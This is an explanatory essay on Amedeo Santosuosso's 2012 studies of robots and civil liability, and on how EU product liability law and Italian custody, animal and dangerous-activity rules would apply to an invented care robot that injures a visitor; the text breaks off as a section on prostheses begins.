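# Amedeo Santosuosso on robots and civil liability in European law

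## The 2012 writings and the question they asked

Amedeo Santosuosso (born 1950) is an Italian jurist and former judge. In 2012 he and several colleagues published two early studies of robots and civil liability, the duty to compensate another person for harm. If a machine that chooses some of its own movements injures somebody, a court has to decide who pays, but it has only rules that legislators wrote for harm caused by faulty goods, animals, pupils or employees. Santosuosso and his colleagues examined whether these rules were adequate for robots.

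### The authors and the two texts

Santosuosso's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists his service as a judge in Milan from 1978 to February 2019. He heard juvenile cases first, then labour cases, and in 2004 moved to the Court of Appeal, where he presided over the First Civil Section from 2014. In 2004 he also helped to found the University of Pavia's European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies. He was its president until 2015 and then became its scientific director. Most of his earlier books deal with medicine, genetics and neuroscience, and he turned to robots late. He was a sitting appeal judge when he wrote about them, which is perhaps why he began with rules that a court could apply immediately.

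Chiara Boscarato, a scholarship fellow at the Pavia centre, had addressed the question shortly before him. Her chapter "Who is responsible for a robot's actions?" was an initial examination of Italian law from a European perspective. It appeared in the 2011 volume *Technologies on the stand* with van den Berg's *Techno-elicitation*, a chapter on regulating people's behaviour through the design of robots.

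Santosuosso, Boscarato and Franco Caroleo then wrote "Robot e diritto: una prima ricognizione" ("Robots and law: a first survey"), published in the July–August 2012 issue of *La Nuova Giurisprudenza Civile Commentata*, an Italian journal of private law (pp. 494–516). The paper covered more than machines that move about on their own. In *La regolazione della Robotica e dell'Intelligenza artificiale*, the jurist Elettra Stradella cites it on neuro-prostheses (artificial parts that work with the wearer's nervous system) and on who is responsible for harm they cause to the wearer or others.

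The other text, *Robots, market and civil liability* (Santosuosso, Boscarato and colleagues, 2012), is in English and had a different audience. Roberto Labruto and Christophe Leroux joined the three Italians in writing it. Santosuosso and colleagues presented the eight-page paper in Paris in September 2012 at RO-MAN, a symposium on how robots and people interact, organised by the engineers' association IEEE.

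Corselli (2022), in *Tecnologie robotiche e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, a comparative study of robots and tort law, places the conference paper within euRobotics, a European project that began in 2010 to bring academic and industrial roboticists together. The project's legal group ended its work in 2012 with a suggestion for a green paper, the European Commission's term for a discussion document meant to open a consultation. The French lawyer Alain Bensoussan (2015), in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale*, dates the suggestion to 31 December 2012. Santosuosso co-wrote the suggestion, according to a biography on the website Freedom of Research. The University of Würzburg reported in *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013) that its research unit had helped with the proposals. Corselli counts the conference paper among the studies on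 which the group based the final document.

### Survey first, reform later

According to the abstract of the conference paper, Santosuosso and colleagues meant to offer a general framework for exploring existing laws from a European perspective, and then to check whether those laws were adequate for robots in two areas, the consumer market and civil liability. By Corselli's account, they would start with the European rules that set safety standards for products, and only then identify the situations in which people were likely to end up in court over a robot. They reasoned that liability for robots should be connected to safety standards, so that society could benefit from the machines without weakening rights that the law already protects.

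Not everyone thinks existing rules are a good place to look. Stradella calls applying general liability rules to robots a "zero option", which writers on the subject now tend to exclude because the technology changes too fast and differs too much from one device to the next. Corselli takes nearly the opposite view, that continental and common-law systems have the tools they need, at least for now. Both sides seem to need the survey, because nobody can show that a rule fails for robots without first applying it to one.

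In the 2012 abstract, Santosuosso and colleagues also wrote of "exponential growth" in robotics and expected the singularity, which they defined as the point where artificial systems reach and exceed human capabilities, within a few decades. The liability question hardly depends on this forecast, because a robot far below human ability can still injure someone. The forecast is more relevant to another topic in the abstract, the "level of subjectivity" that lawyers might recognise in a robot, meaning how far the law should treat it as a subject with its own rights and duties.

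### Civil liability in outline

Suppose a homeowner pays a firm to mow the lawn with a robot, and the robot never turns up. Any claim the homeowner has against the firm is a matter of contractual liability, because the two have a contract. If the robot does turn up and runs into a neighbour, the neighbour's claim falls under non-contractual liability, also called tort liability, because he has no contract with the firm or the homeowner.

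The two claimants have to prove different things. Under the general rule of Italian contract law, the homeowner shows the contract and points to the missing work, and the firm must then prove that it did the work or that something outside its control prevented it. Under the ordinary tort rule, which is based on fault, the neighbour must prove his injury, somebody's carelessness or intention, and the causal link between them. Strict liability does not depend on fault, though some defences may remain, so the neighbour would not have to prove carelessness under a strict rule. He would still have to prove that he suffered harm and what caused it.

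Robots complicate both. Corselli points out that fault rules in Western legal systems are tied to the idea that the careless person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to apply when nobody can fully reconstruct how the machine arrived at its movement. He quotes RoboLaw researchers, whose European project followed euRobotics, as writing in 2014 that a maker, owner or user may be liable for fault if the robot's behaviour traces back to them and they could have foreseen and avoided it. They may be strictly liable if, for instance, the robot counts as a dangerous object or falls under product-liability rules. But evidence linking a person's conduct to the damage is hard to find, particularly where no one distinctly controls what the robot does.

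Strict liability removes only part of that difficulty. Stradella recalls the death of Christian Kandlbauer, an Austrian who wore an advanced artificial arm and died in a car crash. Nobody could establish whether the arm played any part in the crash. Under strict liability, a claimant would not have had to prove fault but would still have had to prove that the arm was a cause.

Product liability is largely governed by European law. Under a 1985 directive, a producer is liable for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. Most other liability rules are national. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) found no liability rules made specifically for robots and AI at either level, so it reviewed the product directive for the Union and the civil-law and common-law systems for the Member States. An inquiry "from a European perspective" therefore has to be in large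 part an inquiry into a particular country's law, which for the Pavia group was Italy's. It also means that the same accident can have different legal outcomes in different countries. This was still a concern in 2025, when the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* argued for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator, to keep national rules from diverging.

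### A thing or an agent

Which of these rules applies depends on what a lawyer takes a robot to be. Santosuosso later charted the options in *Robotics and the Law*, a set of slides for a talk in Munich with his Pavia colleague Barbara Bottalico. The slides, which are undated but no earlier than 2015, show two legal possibilities. A robot can be a thing or product, or it can be a non-human agent.

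Santosuosso and Bottalico define a thing as any tangible movable item, except goods sold by authority of law, water and gas, and electricity. This follows, almost word for word, the 1999 European directive on the sale of consumer goods, which their slides list among the laws on robots as products. The definition was written for sales and does not carry over neatly to liability, since the 1985 product directive expressly counts electricity as a product. The word "tangible" matters more. Physical robots fit on the product side of their chart, but purely digital software agents, which the slides elsewhere include among autonomous systems, would have no place there.

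Once a robot counts as a product, many European rules apply to it before anyone is hurt. According to the slides, the maker of a machine must meet essential health and safety requirements, put together a technical file, follow a conformity assessment procedure, draw up a declaration of conformity and mark the machine. Civil liability arises only if the machine still causes harm.

Santosuosso and Bottalico define the non-human agent as an "entity able to ACT, considering its actions in the area of legal responsibility". This need not mean that the robot itself pays for the harm it causes. An employer answers for an employee's actions (vicarious liability), and parents and teachers may answer for a child's. Treating a robot as an agent similarly means looking at what it did, and leaves open who pays. For the robot itself to owe compensation, the law would also have to grant it an electronic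 personality, a legal status under which it could hold assets and be liable. The chart also includes "E-Personhood" as one of several fields of law, alongside ordinary ones such as consumer protection and criminal law.

A robot's ability might move it from one side of the chart to the other. The slides include a scale of ability that Santosuosso and Bottalico took from the glossaries of a 2009 research agenda for European robotics. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are tele-operated, autonomous, cognitive, learning, decision-making and adaptive. A person steers a tele-operated robot from a distance, so there is little reason to think of it as anything but a tool. At higher levels, more of what the robot does comes from what it has learned since it left the factory, and the comparison with an agent becomes less far-fetched.

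The scale is handy, but it probably should not carry much legal weight. The best reason for doubt comes from the same talk, in which Santosuosso and Bottalico borrow from the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor and the computer scientist Andrea Omicini an account of autonomy with three dimensions: independence from human direction, cognitive skill, and an internal architecture that lets a system pursue goals and adapt. A system can rank high on one and low on another. A landmine, once laid, is completely independent but has almost no cognitive skill. A targeting system that follows a target and calculates trajectories has a great deal of skill but does nothing until an operator pushes the button. Neither fits well on a single scale. The difference matters for liability because a court can judge the conduct of the targeting system's operator at the moment of harm, whereas a landmine has no operator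 at that moment. In their slides, Santosuosso and Bottalico mark whether a human is still in the loop as the crucial point.

### Two ways for a robot to do harm

The conference paper started from the accident instead of the machine. In a passage that Corselli quotes, Santosuosso and colleagues set contractual liability aside and divided non-contractual liability into two cases. A robot may cause damage because of a manufacturing defect, or "simply by acting or reacting with humans in an open environment". A home or a pavement is open in this sense because people come and go and do things that nobody planned for. They presumably did not mean a factory robot arm behind a fence, where engineers have decided in advance what will come within reach.

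An accident in an open environment could fall on the product side of the chart, as a manufacturing defect does, rather than on the agent side. A manufacturing defect, in the usual sense, is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a bad weld or a loose sensor. Product liability defines a defect more broadly, as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a robot that matches its design in every detail might still lack that. The two cases do differ in the evidence they leave. An engineer who takes the robot apart can find a bad weld, but may find nothing broken in a robot that has spent months learning in somebody's kitchen.

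In an invented example, the home-robot case, Anna has a care robot at home that learns from use. The robot knocks down her visitor, Bruno, causing him 20,000 euros in losses. Bruno has no contract with Anna, the shop that sold the robot or the company that made it. Experts examine the robot and find no manufacturing fault.

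## The robot as a defective product

The 2012 conference paper describes two kinds of accident, and harm from a manufacturing defect is much the easier one for a court to handle. If a bad weld in Anna's robot had given way and its arm had fallen on Bruno, he would have an ordinary product claim, and it would hardly matter that the product was a robot. But the experts found no bad weld, so to win under product liability, Bruno has to show that a robot can be defective even though it left the factory exactly as its maker intended.

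### Safety rules before the accident

Santosuosso and colleagues listed market standards and safety requirements, alongside liability, among the legal questions that robots raise. In their later slides, Santosuosso and Bottalico named three European directives that apply to robots as products. The Machinery Directive (2006/42) sets out what a maker must do to put the CE mark on a machine, which shows that it meets European requirements. The General Product Safety Directive (2001/95) requires producers to supply consumers only with safe products. The Consumer Sales Directive (1999/44) gives a buyer remedies against the seller, such as repair or replacement, when goods do not match the contract. Regulation 2023/988 has since replaced the product safety directive, a 2019 directive has replaced the sales directive, and another 2023 regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January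 2027.

None of these directives gives Bruno compensation. The first two mainly concern makers' duties to public authorities, and the third protects Anna, who bought the robot. Bruno can still use the safety rules as evidence. If the maker skipped a required safety check, a court has good reason to find the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The Italian private lawyer Andrea Bertolini points out in *Robots as Products* (2013) that a maker who meets technical standards can still be liable, because those standards are usually minimum conditions for reaching the market. The 1985 product directive excuses a maker for complying only where a legal requirement itself caused the danger, so a CE mark on Anna's robot would not defeat Bruno's claim.

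The slides' definition of a product comes from sales law, and liability law has since moved further from it. The 2024 directive that replaced the 1985 one expressly covers gas and water, which the sales definition leaves out, and software, which is intangible. Under Italy's draft law implementing the new directive, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante attuazione della direttiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026), goods sold by court order may also lead to liability unless the debtor has formally reported the defect.

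### Bruno's claim under the 1985 directive

Directive 85/374 governs robots that reached the European market before 9 December 2026. The robot is a movable thing and therefore a product. Bruno does not need to have bought it, because the directive protects bystanders too.

A person injured by a robot can sue the producer, meaning the company that made the finished robot, the maker of a defective component, or a firm that put its own name on the machine. If the robot came from outside the European Union, the injured person can also sue the importer. The shop that sold the robot is liable only if nobody can identify the producer and the shop does not name either the producer or its own supplier within a reasonable time.

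Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect in all the circumstances, including how the producer presented it, what use the producer could reasonably expect, and when it went into circulation. The standard is that of the public at large, so it does not matter whether Bruno himself was nervous of robots or trusted them completely. As Bertolini observes, European law does not separate manufacturing defects, design defects and missing warnings as American law does. The experts have ruled out only a manufacturing defect. The design may still have been unsafe, or the instructions may have left out a warning that Anna needed.

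The damage is the simplest part. Bruno's 20,000 euros would count as damage to the extent that they consist of medical bills and earnings lost through his injury. Whether he also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two. For the causal link, he has to show that the defect caused his fall. Showing that the robot hit him is not enough, since a perfectly safe robot might have hit him as well.

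If Bruno gets this far, the producer still has defences, two of which matter for a robot that learns. The producer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, or came about afterwards. It also escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which lawyers call the development-risk defence.

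Suppose the robot moved slowly around people when Anna bought it. Over the following months it learned that she was pleased when her tea came quickly, and it began to take the corner from the kitchen at speed. One afternoon it hit Bruno, who was standing behind the corner. The maker can argue that it sold a safe robot and that the danger developed in Anna's flat. Under the later-defect defence, it only has to show that this is probable.

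### Whether a learned habit is a defect

The maker assumes that the defect, if there is one, is the robot's habit of hurrying round the corner. This view has some merit. Under the 1985 directive, the court must consider the time when the product went into circulation, and two identical robots may behave quite differently after a year in different homes. It can seem unfair to hold the maker liable for what one of them learned in Anna's household.

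The robot's habit of trading safety for speed may appear only after the sale, but whatever allowed the habit to form was already there on the day of sale. Similarly, a ladder made of wood that rots too quickly is sound when sold, yet few people would say that its defect came about later. The Italian jurist De Mari Casareto dal Verme (2024), in *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità civile*, similarly treats the outward "behaviour" of an AI system as an intrinsic characteristic of the product. On this view, a court can test behaviour for safety, much as it would test the strength of a ladder.

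Bruno might then argue, at the other extreme, that any capacity to learn unsafe behaviour is a defect. That is too broad, because almost any robot that learns could learn something unsafe in some household. Every injury would then prove a defect, and the maker would in effect be insuring everyone who came near its robots. Under the directive, people are entitled to expect a certain level of safety, but not complete safety. If the maker had fixed a top speed near people that learning could not alter, and Bruno had walked backwards into a slow-moving robot, it is hard to see what more he was entitled to expect.

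It is probably better to ask whether the maker put adequate limits on what the robot could learn. If the maker could have set a speed limit or fitted a sensor that stopped the robot at blind corners, and did neither, Bruno has a good argument that the robot was defective from the first day. Proving this would be hard, because he would need to know how the robot learns, which limits it had and what the maker's tests showed, and the company he is suing holds nearly all of that information.

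### Bertolini's case for treating robots as products

Bertolini, who worked on the RoboLaw project, comes closer to Bruno's position. He begins by rejecting a general law of robots. Santosuosso, Boscarato and Caroleo had defined a robot in their Italian article as a machine that autonomously performs a task, which Bertolini finds too broad to distinguish robots from other devices that run unattended. He would look instead for a particular feature that might make existing liability rules unsuitable, and the obvious candidates are autonomy and learning.

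Santosuosso thinks autonomy would change the legal position only if a machine were self-aware and could set its own goals. A robot that works without supervision still works toward goals that people gave it, however many choices it makes along the way. In his view it remains an object that someone designed and sold, so the natural rules to apply are those on products.

Bertolini argues that learning makes less difference than people suppose. Much of it happens during development, and the maker should not release the robot until it has learned enough to be safe. He borrows the Italian article's example of a robot guide dog for blind people. Nobody would hand over a live guide dog halfway through its training, and he would hold the robot to at least the same standard of safety. He also treats any learning that continues after sale as the producer's choice.

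His main example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The philosopher Andreas Matthias used this example to argue for a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible. Bertolini sees no gap, because anyone could foresee that traffic in a large building will vary. In his view, the producer should have kept the lift from adapting to a few unusual days and fitted an override for emergencies.

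The lift also shows why the development-risk defence should rarely help the maker of a learning robot. Bertolini separates behaviour that nobody can predict in detail from risks that nobody could know about. The maker of Anna's robot could not have predicted that it would hurry round that particular corner with the tea, but the maker could easily have foreseen that a robot rewarded for speed might move too fast around visitors. The defence would fit better if the learning method had overridden a fixed speed limit in a way that no engineer anywhere then understood.

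This is persuasive on whether product liability can deal with robots, but Bertolini is more doubtful about whether it gives people the right incentives. He argues that making producers pay even for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented does not make products safer and only adds the cost of insurance to the price. He also reports a complaint that the directive protects consumers poorly because so few European cases have been decided under it.

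The point about insurance seems a little too strong, since a higher price also means that fewer people buy the risky product, which leads to fewer accidents. It is more convincing when the market is small. Bertolini gives the example of a robotic prosthesis, which has few potential users and may be used anywhere, whether in the kitchen or while driving. Strict liability for everything that might go wrong could keep such a device off the market, so he would consider other ways of compensating victims. An autonomous vacuum cleaner, by contrast, needs no special treatment. Anna's robot falls somewhere between the two. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on RoboLaw, published on the European Commission's research website, the project proposed special liability rules for healthcare robots, including care robots.

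### The same accident under the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) keeps the basic structure of the old law. Bruno must still prove damage, defect and causation, but not fault. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds the main differences in the rules on digital products and in easier proof, and both would help Bruno.

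Software is now a product whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If another company supplied the AI model that steers Anna's robot, that company counts as a manufacturer. If the model was defective and the robot's maker built it in, Bruno can claim the full sum from either company.

For the first time, the text addresses learning after sale. Article 7 requires a court assessing a defect to consider the effect of any ability to go on learning. The preamble goes further, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". That sentence guides interpretation and does not create a separate rule, though read alone it comes close to the extreme argument that every capacity for unsafe learning is a defect. Article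 7 makes learning one of several circumstances, so the maker of a robot with sensible limits should still be able to defend itself.

The bigger change is to the later-defect defence. The maker can no longer use it when the defect is due to software within its control, and it has control for as long as it can supply updates. The preamble expressly mentions machine-learning algorithms. So if the maker can still send updates to Anna's robot, it cannot avoid liability by showing that the robot learned to hurry after it left the shop. A maker that cut the connection on the day of sale might keep the defence, which oddly gives makers a reason to cut it. But a court could well decide that a robot that keeps learning, and that nobody can correct, was unsafe from the start.

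If Anna had ignored an update that would have slowed the robot down, and nothing else had been wrong with the robot, the maker would probably not be liable, because installing the update was outside the maker's control. If the robot was defective anyway, Anna's neglect would not reduce what the maker owes Bruno. Only Bruno's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, could reduce it.

Bruno first has to make his claim plausible with evidence he can find himself, such as his medical records and Anna's account of how the robot had been speeding up. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which might include movement logs, test results and complaints from other homes, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the robot was defective if the maker does not comply, or if the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this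 kind of harm. The second presumption ties liability more closely to the product safety rules.

An "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use leads to the same presumption. Bruno could argue that this applies, but the preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle, and the maker would answer that the robot was working as it had learned to. He would do better with the rule for complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, he need only show that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The European Parliament and Council name machine learning as one source of such difficulty, and Bruno would not have to explain how the system works internally. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions, and disclosure may well help it do so. For example, logs showing that the robot was moving at its lowest speed would badly damage Bruno's case.

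The development-risk defence survives, but the directive extends the inquiry beyond what was knowable on the day of sale to what became knowable while the maker kept control of the product. If reports of speeding robots had come in from other homes before Bruno's fall, the maker would find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. Member States may remove the defence for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it, but Italy's draft keeps it.

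### Which robots the new rules cover

As first printed, the 2024 directive applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The old directive continues to apply to products marketed before that date, so a robot first sold on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 7 May, closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

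The applicable law depends on when the product reached the market, not on when the accident happened. If Anna's robot reached the market in November 2026 and knocked Bruno down in 2029, he would have to rely on the 1985 rules. Claims under both directives expire ten years after the product reaches the market, so courts may hear new cases under the old law until late 2036.

Learning might move some robots from the old rules to the new ones. According to the preamble, a product that is substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly made available when the change occurs. The change must affect the robot's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard, alter an existing one or increase the risk. Learning to bring tea faster may not be enough, but a robot that taught itself to lift people out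 of bed would be more likely to qualify.

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Italy's cabinet gave its draft decree preliminary approval only on 4 August 2026 and sent it to parliament three days later. On 16 September, the justice committee of the lower house was still hearing a consumer group, lawyers and law professors on the text, as recorded in Radio Radicale's *Commissione Giustizia della Camera* (2026).

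The draft replaces the product liability articles of Italy's Consumer Code and mostly follows the directive. However, the Camera dei Deputati text measures a defect by the safety that "a consumer" may legitimately expect, where the directive refers to "a person". Bruno was only visiting, so he may not count as a consumer. This should not defeat his claim, because the directive forbids Member States to give less protection than it does, and Italian judges must interpret the code accordingly. The draft also adds a presumption, more useful to Bruno, that a product is defective if a court has already found a defect in another from the same production series.

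If Italy misses the deadline, Bruno could not rely directly on the directive against the maker, because under settled European law an untransposed directive does not impose duties on private parties. Italian courts would have to keep applying the existing code, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the new rules.

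## The robot as a thing or animal in someone's keeping

Even if the maker did nothing wrong, Bruno may have a claim against Anna. This is the conference paper's second case, harm without a manufacturing defect. The constitutional lawyer Salazar (2014), in *Umano, troppo umano...o no?*, describes much the same situation. A robot may do harm precisely because it works correctly, since it can adapt to unexpected events only within the limits of its algorithms. Salazar finds it hard to see who would then be liable, since nobody can seriously expect the robot to pay.

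Articles 2047 to 2052 of the Italian Civil Code make people liable for harm done by those they supervise or employ, by their things and animals, or by their dangerous activities. None of these rules requires a defect.

It is unclear which of these rules the Pavia group preferred in 2012. The abstract of the paper by Santosuosso and colleagues names no national rule. Salazar cites the group's Italian article for its advice to define robots by what they do and for its list of market directives, and Stradella cites it on prostheses, but neither reports a choice of liability rule. In their later slides, Santosuosso and Bottalico ask who is responsible when a care robot harms its user, and leave the question open. The results for Anna below do not come from their texts.

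### The rules one by one

Under Article 2051, people are liable for harm caused by things in their custody unless they prove a fortuitous event. The keeper is whoever actually controls the thing, often the owner but sometimes a tenant or borrower. Anna lives with the robot and decides when it runs, so she is the obvious keeper. Bruno has to prove that the robot knocked him down and that this cost him 20,000 euros. He does not have to prove that the robot was defective or that Anna was careless.

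The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, regards this as strict liability, and its United Sections confirmed this in judgment no. 20943 of 2022. Showing that she followed the manual therefore doesn't help Anna. The private-law scholar Procida Mirabelli di Lauro (2020), in *Le intelligenze artificiali tra responsabilità civile e sicurezza sociale*, quotes an earlier ruling that a careful keeper is just as liable as a negligent one. To avoid liability, Anna has to prove an outside cause that was unforeseeable and unavoidable, such as an earthquake. She is still liable if nobody can find out why the robot moved as it did.

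Bruno's own behaviour can also count against him. In 2017 the Court held that a victim's carelessness frees the keeper from liability only if the keeper could not reasonably have expected it. Under rulings since 2023, which are harder on victims, carelessness is enough to reduce the compensation, or to rule it out if it was the only real cause of the accident. If Bruno was reading his phone as he came round the corner, he may get less than 20,000 euros.

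Anna might argue that the robot's own behaviour was the fortuitous event, since nobody could have predicted it. Alovisio, Blengino and colleagues (2015) write in *The Law of Service Robots* that an unpredictable action may count as a fortuitous event or may make somebody liable, depending on the case. But the Court requires an outside cause, and a learned habit comes from inside the robot. French judges rejected a similar defence in 1896, after a tugboat's boiler exploded. They did not let the owner escape liability by proving that the builder was at fault or that the flaw was hidden. A stranger hacking into the robot would more plausibly count as an outside cause.

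Article 2052 makes the owner of an animal, or the person using it at the time, liable for the harm it does. The only defence is again a fortuitous event. If a court applied this rule to robots by analogy, Anna would pay Bruno as she would under the custody rule. The two rules could lead to different results if the robot rolled out of the front door and hit somebody in the next street. An animal's owner is liable even when the animal has strayed or escaped, whereas a keeper might argue that she no longer had control, though that argument would be weak if she had left the door open.

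Under Article 2050, anyone who causes harm while carrying out a dangerous activity must pay damages unless they prove that they took all suitable measures to avoid the harm. This is formally a defence based on care, which Article 2051 does not allow. But according to Procida Mirabelli di Lauro, judges often take the accident itself as proof that the measures were inadequate, so defendants can rarely escape liability without proving an outside cause. Ruffolo, in *Artificial Intelligence e responsabilità*, gives the defence more weight. He would judge the measures by what people knew beforehand and by whether they suited the general danger, even if they failed to prevent the particular accident.

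It is less clear that having a care robot at home is a dangerous activity. Ruffolo reports that experts who advised the Italian economic development ministry in 2019 saw no reason to exclude robots that interact with people from that category. He adds that a machine can make life safer in general but more dangerous for a few. Driverless cars, for instance, may prevent most accidents and still be a new threat to pedestrians who cross outside the marked crossing. Anna's robot could likewise be safer for Anna than carrying a hot teapot herself but more dangerous for a visitor behind a corner.

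Procida Mirabelli di Lauro reserves Article 2050 for a continuous, coordinated series of acts, and applies Article 2051 when the issue is the use, direction and control of a thing. Under that division, Anna is a keeper, while a company running care robots in fifty homes might be carrying on a dangerous activity. The robots' maker might be too, since Italian courts have already applied Article 2050 to producers of gas cylinders, fireworks and medicines, reasoning that the danger of making them passes into the product. Ruffolo thinks an injured person can use Article 2050 alongside product liability, because it depends on danger rather than a defect.

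Articles 2047 and 2048 concern people under supervision. Under Article 2047, whoever must supervise a person who cannot understand or control their actions must pay for the harm that person does, unless the supervisor proves they could not have prevented it. Article 2048 applies a similar rule to parents and guardians for the unlawful acts of minors who live with them, and to teachers and masters of a trade for pupils and apprentices in their charge.

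Ruffolo rejects both articles for AI because legislators wrote them for human beings and human misconduct, and he finds too little in common to extend them by analogy. Anna does resemble a parent in that her robot picked up its hurry from her, and Italian courts expect parents to show that they brought the child up properly, as well as that they could not have stopped the act. But Bruno would have little reason to rely on these articles anyway. If Anna was asleep in the next room and the robot had never hit anyone before, she might well prove that she could not have prevented the accident, which would not help her under the custody rule.

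| Article | Who is liable | What frees them | Result for Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2051, things in custody | The keeper | A fortuitous event; the victim's carelessness may reduce or exclude payment | Probably liable |
| 2052, animals | The owner, or the person using the animal | A fortuitous event | Liable if the analogy holds, even if the robot strays |
| 2050, dangerous activities | Whoever carries out the activity | Proof of all suitable measures | Probably outside the rule, as a private user |
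| 2047, people lacking capacity | The supervisor | Proof that they could not have prevented the act | Outside the rule; if it applied, she might escape |
| 2048, minors, pupils and apprentices | Parents, guardians, teachers | Proof that they could not have prevented the act | Outside the rule; if it applied, she might escape |

### Whether Anna controls her robot

The custody rule is Bruno's best route to Anna, so the reasoning behind it deserves a closer look. For this case it runs roughly as follows:

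1. Anna controls the robot.
2. The robot caused Bruno's fall.
3. Whoever controls a thing should pay for the harm it causes, unless an outside event was to blame.
4. Therefore, Anna should pay.

The second premise is fairly easy to establish here because the robot moved and hit Bruno. It would be harder if he had tripped over a stationary robot, because he might equally have tripped over a chair.

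The third premise is an old choice about who should bear a loss. In *IA*, an essay on AI liability and Roman law, Cursi (2026) describes the action against the occupant of a building from which somebody had thrown or poured something onto the street. The occupant paid even if someone else had done it. Cursi explains this rule by the need to keep streets safe once Romans lived in multi-storey buildings. A passer-by could seldom tell who had thrown or poured something, but could find out who lived there. Bruno is in a similar position, since he knows whose flat he was in but nothing about the robot's software.

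The first premise is the doubtful one. Anna did not choose the robot's path or speed, and she could not have stopped it in the half-second before it hit Bruno. If custody means directing a thing's movements, she did not have custody of the robot.

Procida Mirabelli di Lauro disagrees with this reading of custody. Italian courts have long applied Article 2051 to things with an "intrinsic dynamism", an energy of their own, and he argues that this makes it the most suitable rule for autonomous software and learning products. He also quotes the Court of Cassation's statement that the rule puts liability on the person in a position to control the thing's risks. Being able to control a thing's risks is a looser requirement than controlling its movements. The tugboat's owner did not control the boiler's pressure from second to second, but he decided whether to run the boiler and who worked beside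 it. Anna can likewise switch the robot off when visitors come, keep it out of the hallway or warn Bruno about the corner.

On this reading the first premise holds only to the extent that Anna can manage the risk. She has a care robot, perhaps because she is frail or has trouble remembering things, and people with such difficulties may be less able to supervise one. A court could then decide that the keeper was someone else, such as the care service that installed the robot and checks on it every week.

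A court could also find that a robot has more than one keeper. French lawyers distinguish custody of a thing's structure from custody of its behaviour. The owner may be liable for internal flaws, while the person who uses and directs the thing may be liable for how it behaves. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro accepts that custody can be divided in Italy too. The distinction works well for a gas bottle that one firm fills and another carries, but it is harder to apply to a learning robot, because the software is part of the robot's structure and also determines its behaviour.

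Procida Mirabelli di Lauro would treat the person who trains an intelligent machine as its keeper if the data they supply determines what it does. Ruffolo includes anyone who exposes the machine to experiences that instruct or steer it. He probably has professionals in mind, but his wording also covers Anna, whose pleasure at getting her tea quickly taught the robot to hurry. It seems harsh to call her a trainer when she didn't know she was training anything. It would be fairer to call the company the trainer, since it decided that her smiles should count as a reward.

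### What the comparison with animals leaves out

An animal's owner is liable even though the animal moves by itself, so the animal rule seems to avoid the problem with the first premise. According to Ruffolo, the ministry's experts found the analogy "not without charm". He also quotes the German scholar Herbert Zech, who finds the analogy especially convincing for artificial neural networks about as large as those of small animals. Network size is an odd test, since the same rule applies to the owner of a dog and the owner of a bull.

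Ruffolo does not think Article 2052 applies, because an AI system is a thing and not a living being. He uses animals instead to argue that machines which partly steer themselves are less new than they look. A carter used to hold the reins loosely while the horse followed the road, avoided obstacles and perhaps found its own way home. The carter was still responsible for what the horse did. Vehicles came to depend entirely on the driver only with steam and petrol engines, and Ruffolo thinks that period is now ending.

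French judges had used the comparison even earlier, developing strict liability for animals in the 1880s and extending it to things in the boiler case of 1896. Italy's legislators drew on both lines of cases when they wrote Articles 2051 and 2052. The two rules are therefore very similar, so Bruno loses little if a court refuses to treat the robot as an animal.

The robot resembles an animal in that it moves independently, but the source of that movement is different. Nobody designed the carter's horse. A breeder may have chosen its parents and a trainer may have broken it in, but neither could change its temperament remotely overnight, as the maker of Anna's robot can change the robot's behaviour with an update. People also know roughly what to expect of a horse or a dog, while Anna has only the manual, which may be out of date after the next update.

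When a horse kicked someone, the owner was usually the only sensible person to sue. With a robot, there is also a company that knows more than the owner about the danger and can do more to reduce it. This is a strong reason not to make Anna bear the whole loss, but a weaker reason to stop Bruno from claiming from her. Under Article 2055, when several people are liable for the same harm, each owes the victim the full amount, even if they are liable on different grounds. Procida Mirabelli di Lauro considers this rule essential for AI, because otherwise the many firms involved could blame one another until the victim gave up.

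Whoever pays can then recover a share from the others. Suppose Anna pays Bruno 20,000 euros and the maker is also liable. If the court cannot tell how much each contributed, Anna and the maker split the loss equally and she gets 10,000 euros back. But if nobody can prove a defect, and no other rule makes the maker liable, she gets nothing back. In that case the animal analogy is unfair to her, because she pays in full for behaviour that another party designed. Salazar would require buyers of autonomous robots to take out insurance, as Italy's aviation authority already required for drones. This would protect Anna from ruin, though users would still bear the cost.

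### When the robot is part of the body

Custody becomes stranger still when the machine is attached to its keeper, as with the neural prostheses in the Italian article of 2012.

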